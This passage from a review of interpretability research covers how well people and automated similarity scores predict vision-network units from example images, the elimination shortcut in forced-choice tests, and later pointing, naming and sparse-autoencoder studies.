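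With natural exemplars, people scored about 80 percent on every model. The researchers found no difference as large as ten percentage points, the threshold they had set for practical relevance. Neither more parameters nor more training data helped, and people scored slightly lower on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (ViT), than on InceptionV1. However, the largest model tested had only 89 million parameters, which was not large even then. The largest vision model at the time had 22 billion, and its developers had not released it.

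Natural exemplars helped people more than feature visualizations in all seven models tested with both. The two ViTs had no synthetic condition because the researchers distrusted the available method for making the images. The team now tuned the visualization settings separately for each unit, so the result answers one objection to the 2021 finding. Visualizations of the adversarially trained network helped people more than those of its ordinary counterpart, but photographs still helped far more. People also had little sense of when the visualizations misled them. With photographs, confident answers were more often correct for almost all models, but with synthetic images this was true of two models at most.

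These scores again come from a best-case test. The strongly activating query images were among roughly the 200 most activating photographs in ImageNet's training set. For ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on captioned images, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task with queries from the 99th percentile of activation. A photograph at that percentile activates the unit more strongly than 99 percent of the others, but about 12,800 photographs activate it more strongly still. Accuracy fell sharply when the reference images were photographs, and almost to chance when they were feature visualizations. With photographs as references, it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The units that people found easy with the most extreme queries were not reliably the ones they still understood on the harder task.

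The harder task would be unfair if a unit's strongest responses had a different cause from its merely strong ones, because the references would then illustrate the wrong cause. The researchers plotted the activations of 15 InceptionV1 units and found a single smooth hump for each, with no separate peak at the top. This makes an abrupt change in behavior less likely, but a polysemantic unit could also produce a smooth hump. In either case, people learned little from the references about how the unit behaves outside its extremes, as Geirhos and colleagues' theorem would lead one to expect.

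### Replacing the participants with a formula

The 2023 experiment cost about $12,000 and covered a tiny fraction of the units in nine models. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) automated it by replacing the participants with DreamSim, an image-similarity model. DreamSim compares two images using features from several vision networks, which its developers adjusted to match people's judgments of similarity. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) had already moved from human to "in-silico" psychophysics.

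For each query image, the method takes its average similarity to the nine strongly activating references and subtracts its average similarity to the nine weakly activating ones. It then subtracts the wrong query's result from the right query's. An S-shaped function turns this difference into a probability of answering correctly:

$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\,\big[\,s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\,\big]\Big)$$

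Here $q^+$ and $q^-$ are the strongly and weakly activating queries, $E^+$ and $E^-$ are the two sets of references, $s$ is the average similarity, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function. The researchers fitted the constant $\alpha$ to human scores for 5 percent of the annotated units. A unit's machine interpretability score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials.

The correlation with human scores was 0.98 across models and 0.80 across individual units. The second number is more impressive, because with only about 30 human answers per unit, chance variation alone would limit the correlation to about 0.82. A high correlation is easier to reach across models, where an older similarity measure also scored 0.98, compared with only about 0.5 across units. The comparison across models had 14 data points rather than nine because it included two models in several settings. If those settings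 were harder versions of the task, they probably account for much of the correlation, since the nine models scored so similarly on the easy version.

The researchers also tested predictions made in advance. For InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest, and recruited 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between. The correlation across the new units was 0.85.

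The formula uses only DreamSim's measure of how much the images look alike, yet it predicts which units people find easy almost as well as the noise in the data allows. People may be solving the original task in much the same way, by judging overall resemblance without working out which feature matters. The correlation doesn't prove this, since a unit with one clear feature will tend to have strongly activating photographs that look alike. But it strengthens the suspicion that the advantage of natural references comes partly from their resemblance to the queries.

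Automation made it possible to score more than 70 million units in 835 models. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and InceptionV1 had the highest. Models that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. Much of the variation came from the worst units, and the models with the widest spread had a distinct group of units near chance.

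The same pattern appeared within a single training run. An untrained ResNet-50 already scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to color. Its score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then declined as accuracy improved. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that networks first learn simple detectors, such as color and shape detectors, and later replace them with more complex ones. If so, a falling score means the features have become harder to recognize from examples, but not necessarily that the network as a whole has become harder to explain.

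The researchers hope that developers will eventually train models to do well on the metric, but they warn that such models might score well and still be hard for people to understand.

### Getting the answer by elimination

According to an appendix in the 2024 paper, participants can solve a trial in two ways. They can recognize what the strongly activating references have in common and choose the query that shares it, or do the same with the weakly activating references and choose the other query. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, show that the second strategy matters. In their example, the weakly activating references show corn, and so does one of the queries. A participant can rule out that query and answer correctly without knowing what the unit detects.

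To measure the effect, they kept the weakly activating references and replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, 25,000th out of 50,000. These photographs should reveal little or nothing about what activates the unit, so people relying on them should score 50 percent. Participants scored 60.0 percent for ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6 percent for ViT-B/32 (46 participants), both significantly above chance.

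Since the shortcut helps more with one model than the other, raw scores are not comparable between models. Colin and colleagues therefore subtracted these baselines from the 2023 scores, which reversed the ranking:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the 2023 study | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative strong references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Points above that baseline | 23 | 26.4 |
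| Share of the possible improvement | 57.5% | 56.9% |

(They give the ViT's advantage over its baseline as 27 points, presumably from unrounded scores.) The shortcut is real, but the new ranking is uncertain. The corrected gap is 3.4 points, and sampling error in the two baselines alone gives it a margin of about 3 points. Any error in the 2023 scores would add to that. Another reasonable correction, shown in the last row of the table, divides each gain by the difference between the baseline and a perfect score, and it leaves the models tied. The main conclusion of 2023, that these models hardly differ, therefore still holds, but small differences in raw scores mean even less than they seemed to.

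Whether elimination is a flaw also depends on the purpose of the test. The weakly activating images are part of the explanation, and someone who uses them to predict the unit's response has passed a test of forward simulation. The score is misleading when researchers take it to show that people know what excites the unit. The machine score has the same weakness, because it rises when the wrong query image resembles the weakly activating references.

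The shortcut could have inflated the advantage of photographs in Borowski's first study, since ruling out a photograph is probably easier when the weakly activating references are photographs too. But it cannot explain the whole advantage, because people still did better with photographs in the single-image condition, which had no weakly activating references. The gap was smaller there than with the full set of references, but people also saw fewer strongly activating images, so removing the shortcut may not be what narrowed it.

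### Pointing to a feature and naming it

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that participants can't solve by ruling out a wrong answer. Both tasks explain a feature in the same way, with a synthetic image made using MACO, nine strongly activating photographs, and heatmaps showing where the feature is active in each. In the pointing task, participents see a new photograph and click where they think the feature is. The score compares the activation at that spot with the rest of the photograph's heatmap, where 50 is the average activation and 100 is the peak. In the naming task, participants describe the feature in a sentence and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. A vision-language model measures how well the description fits the strongly activating images (plausibility, where chance is 0.19), and a text model measures how similar different people's descriptions are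 (agreement).

The researchers tested six vision transformers. Two had learned from labeled images. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many uses. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from unlabeled images, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text. The researchers took features from sparse autoencoders and picked the ones that mattered most to each model's classification of 559 ImageNet photographs. They analyzed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

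| Model | Training | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images only | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images only | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

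All four foundation models did worse on both tasks than ViT-B, the model of similar size trained on labeled data. People felt most confident about DINOv2's features, but they were least accurate at pointing to those features and agreed least about what they were. Leavitt and Morcos had warned about this kind of false confidence.

Interpretability did not correlate significantly with performance on any of three vision benchmarks. It did correlate with how concentrated a feature's activation was within the image (0.91 for pointing and 0.99 for plausibility). Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had looked for a similar link among the units of convolutional networks and found none. The two results are compatible because the first concerns differences between six models and the second concerns differences between units within a model. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that six models are very few for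 separating one cause from another.

The gap between the models depends partly on how the researchers computed the heatmaps. When they rescored the same clicks with a different method, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The test may also favor models trained on labeled categories, because it uses ImageNet photographs and features chosen for their role in ImageNet classification.

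The new tasks may have shortcuts too. A score of 50 in the pointing task represents the average activation in the photograph, not the performance of people who saw no explanation. If features are often active on the main object, someone who always clicks on that object will score above 50 without understanding the features. And because every participant saw synthetic images, photographs and heatmaps together, the results cannot show which of them helped. This design suits a study of models but does not answer Borowski's question about methods. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) argue in *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models* that the field should shift its attention from methods to models.

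### Are single units the right thing to test?

Borowski's task assumes that a single unit is a sensible thing to explain. If a network spreads its features across many units, a low score may only show that the researchers tested the wrong parts of the network. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues found that testing single units can hide differences between models, because superposition affects some models more than others. They therefore used sparse autoencoders in their later study.

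The evidence that sparse autoencoders help in vision is mixed. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel applied their machine score to one layer of InceptionV1, whose units already averaged 0.912, and found no clear gain from sparse autoencoder features. In a less interpretable layer of ResNet-50, units averaged 0.854 and sparse autoencoder features averaged as much as 0.922. Testing single units therefore seems reasonable for InceptionV1, the network Borowski used, but less reasonable for some other networks.

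Sparse autoencoder features also depend on the training run. When Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on each model from a different random start, only about half of the features for CLIP and DINOv3 had a reasonably close match, compared with 84 percent for DINOv2. Leaving out the unmatched features changed each model's pointing score by at most about 3 points, so the comparison of models is less sensitive to the training run than the individual features are.

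Several researchers have recently returned to studying single neurons in language models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and uses neurons to trace circuits. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, estimated that about 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

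Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of sparse autoencoders for language models and found that the features contributing most to the activations were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. Averaging over all features hides this problem. Colin and colleagues excluded features active on more than 10 percent of image patches, so if vision models follow the same pattern, their participants may not have seen some of the features that are hardest to interpret.

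This work on language models doesn't settle the question for vision, but it means researchers can't presume that sparse autoencoder features are always the better choice. They need to compare the features with units on the same task.

### The same standard in language-model research

Barez, Wu and colleagues recommend forward simulation, among other tests, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their November 2026 survey of interpretability for AI safety. They define "explanation utility" as the probability that a person predicts the model's behavior correctly with an explanation, minus the probability without one. In the 2021 occlusion study by Zimmermann and colleagues, people predicted correctly 68% of the time with feature visualizations and 60% without them, a utility of 8 percentage points.

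This is less demanding than Borowski's test, because it compares an explanation with no explanation instead of with a simple alternative. A utility of 8 points does not show that photographs did about as well in the same study. The measure would not detect the elimination shortcut either, since removing the whole explanation also removes the images people use for elimination. The survey's wider protocol does include baseline methods, such as random directions or individual neurons.

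Automated scoring in language-model research has a similar problem with shortcuts. In one common procedure, a language model reads an explanation of a sparse autoencoder feature and judges whether it fits the marked tokens (words or word fragments) in short passages. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored results for 500 features of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. The passages in which a feature was active were usually centered on the token where it responded most strongly. A rule that ignores the explanation and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on passages where the feature is active and on those where it is not.) The stored results did not include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. A rule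 that only counts the marks scored 0.969 and depends less on the reconstruction.

The language models may not have used the shortcut, since they rarely followed the middle-token rule in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. But a high score is poor evidence for an explanation when a rule that ignores the explanation scores higher. Chen recommends reporting every score beside the best result that any such rule achieves on the same items. The occlusion study had already made a similar comparison with its main-object strategy, which ignores the reference images.
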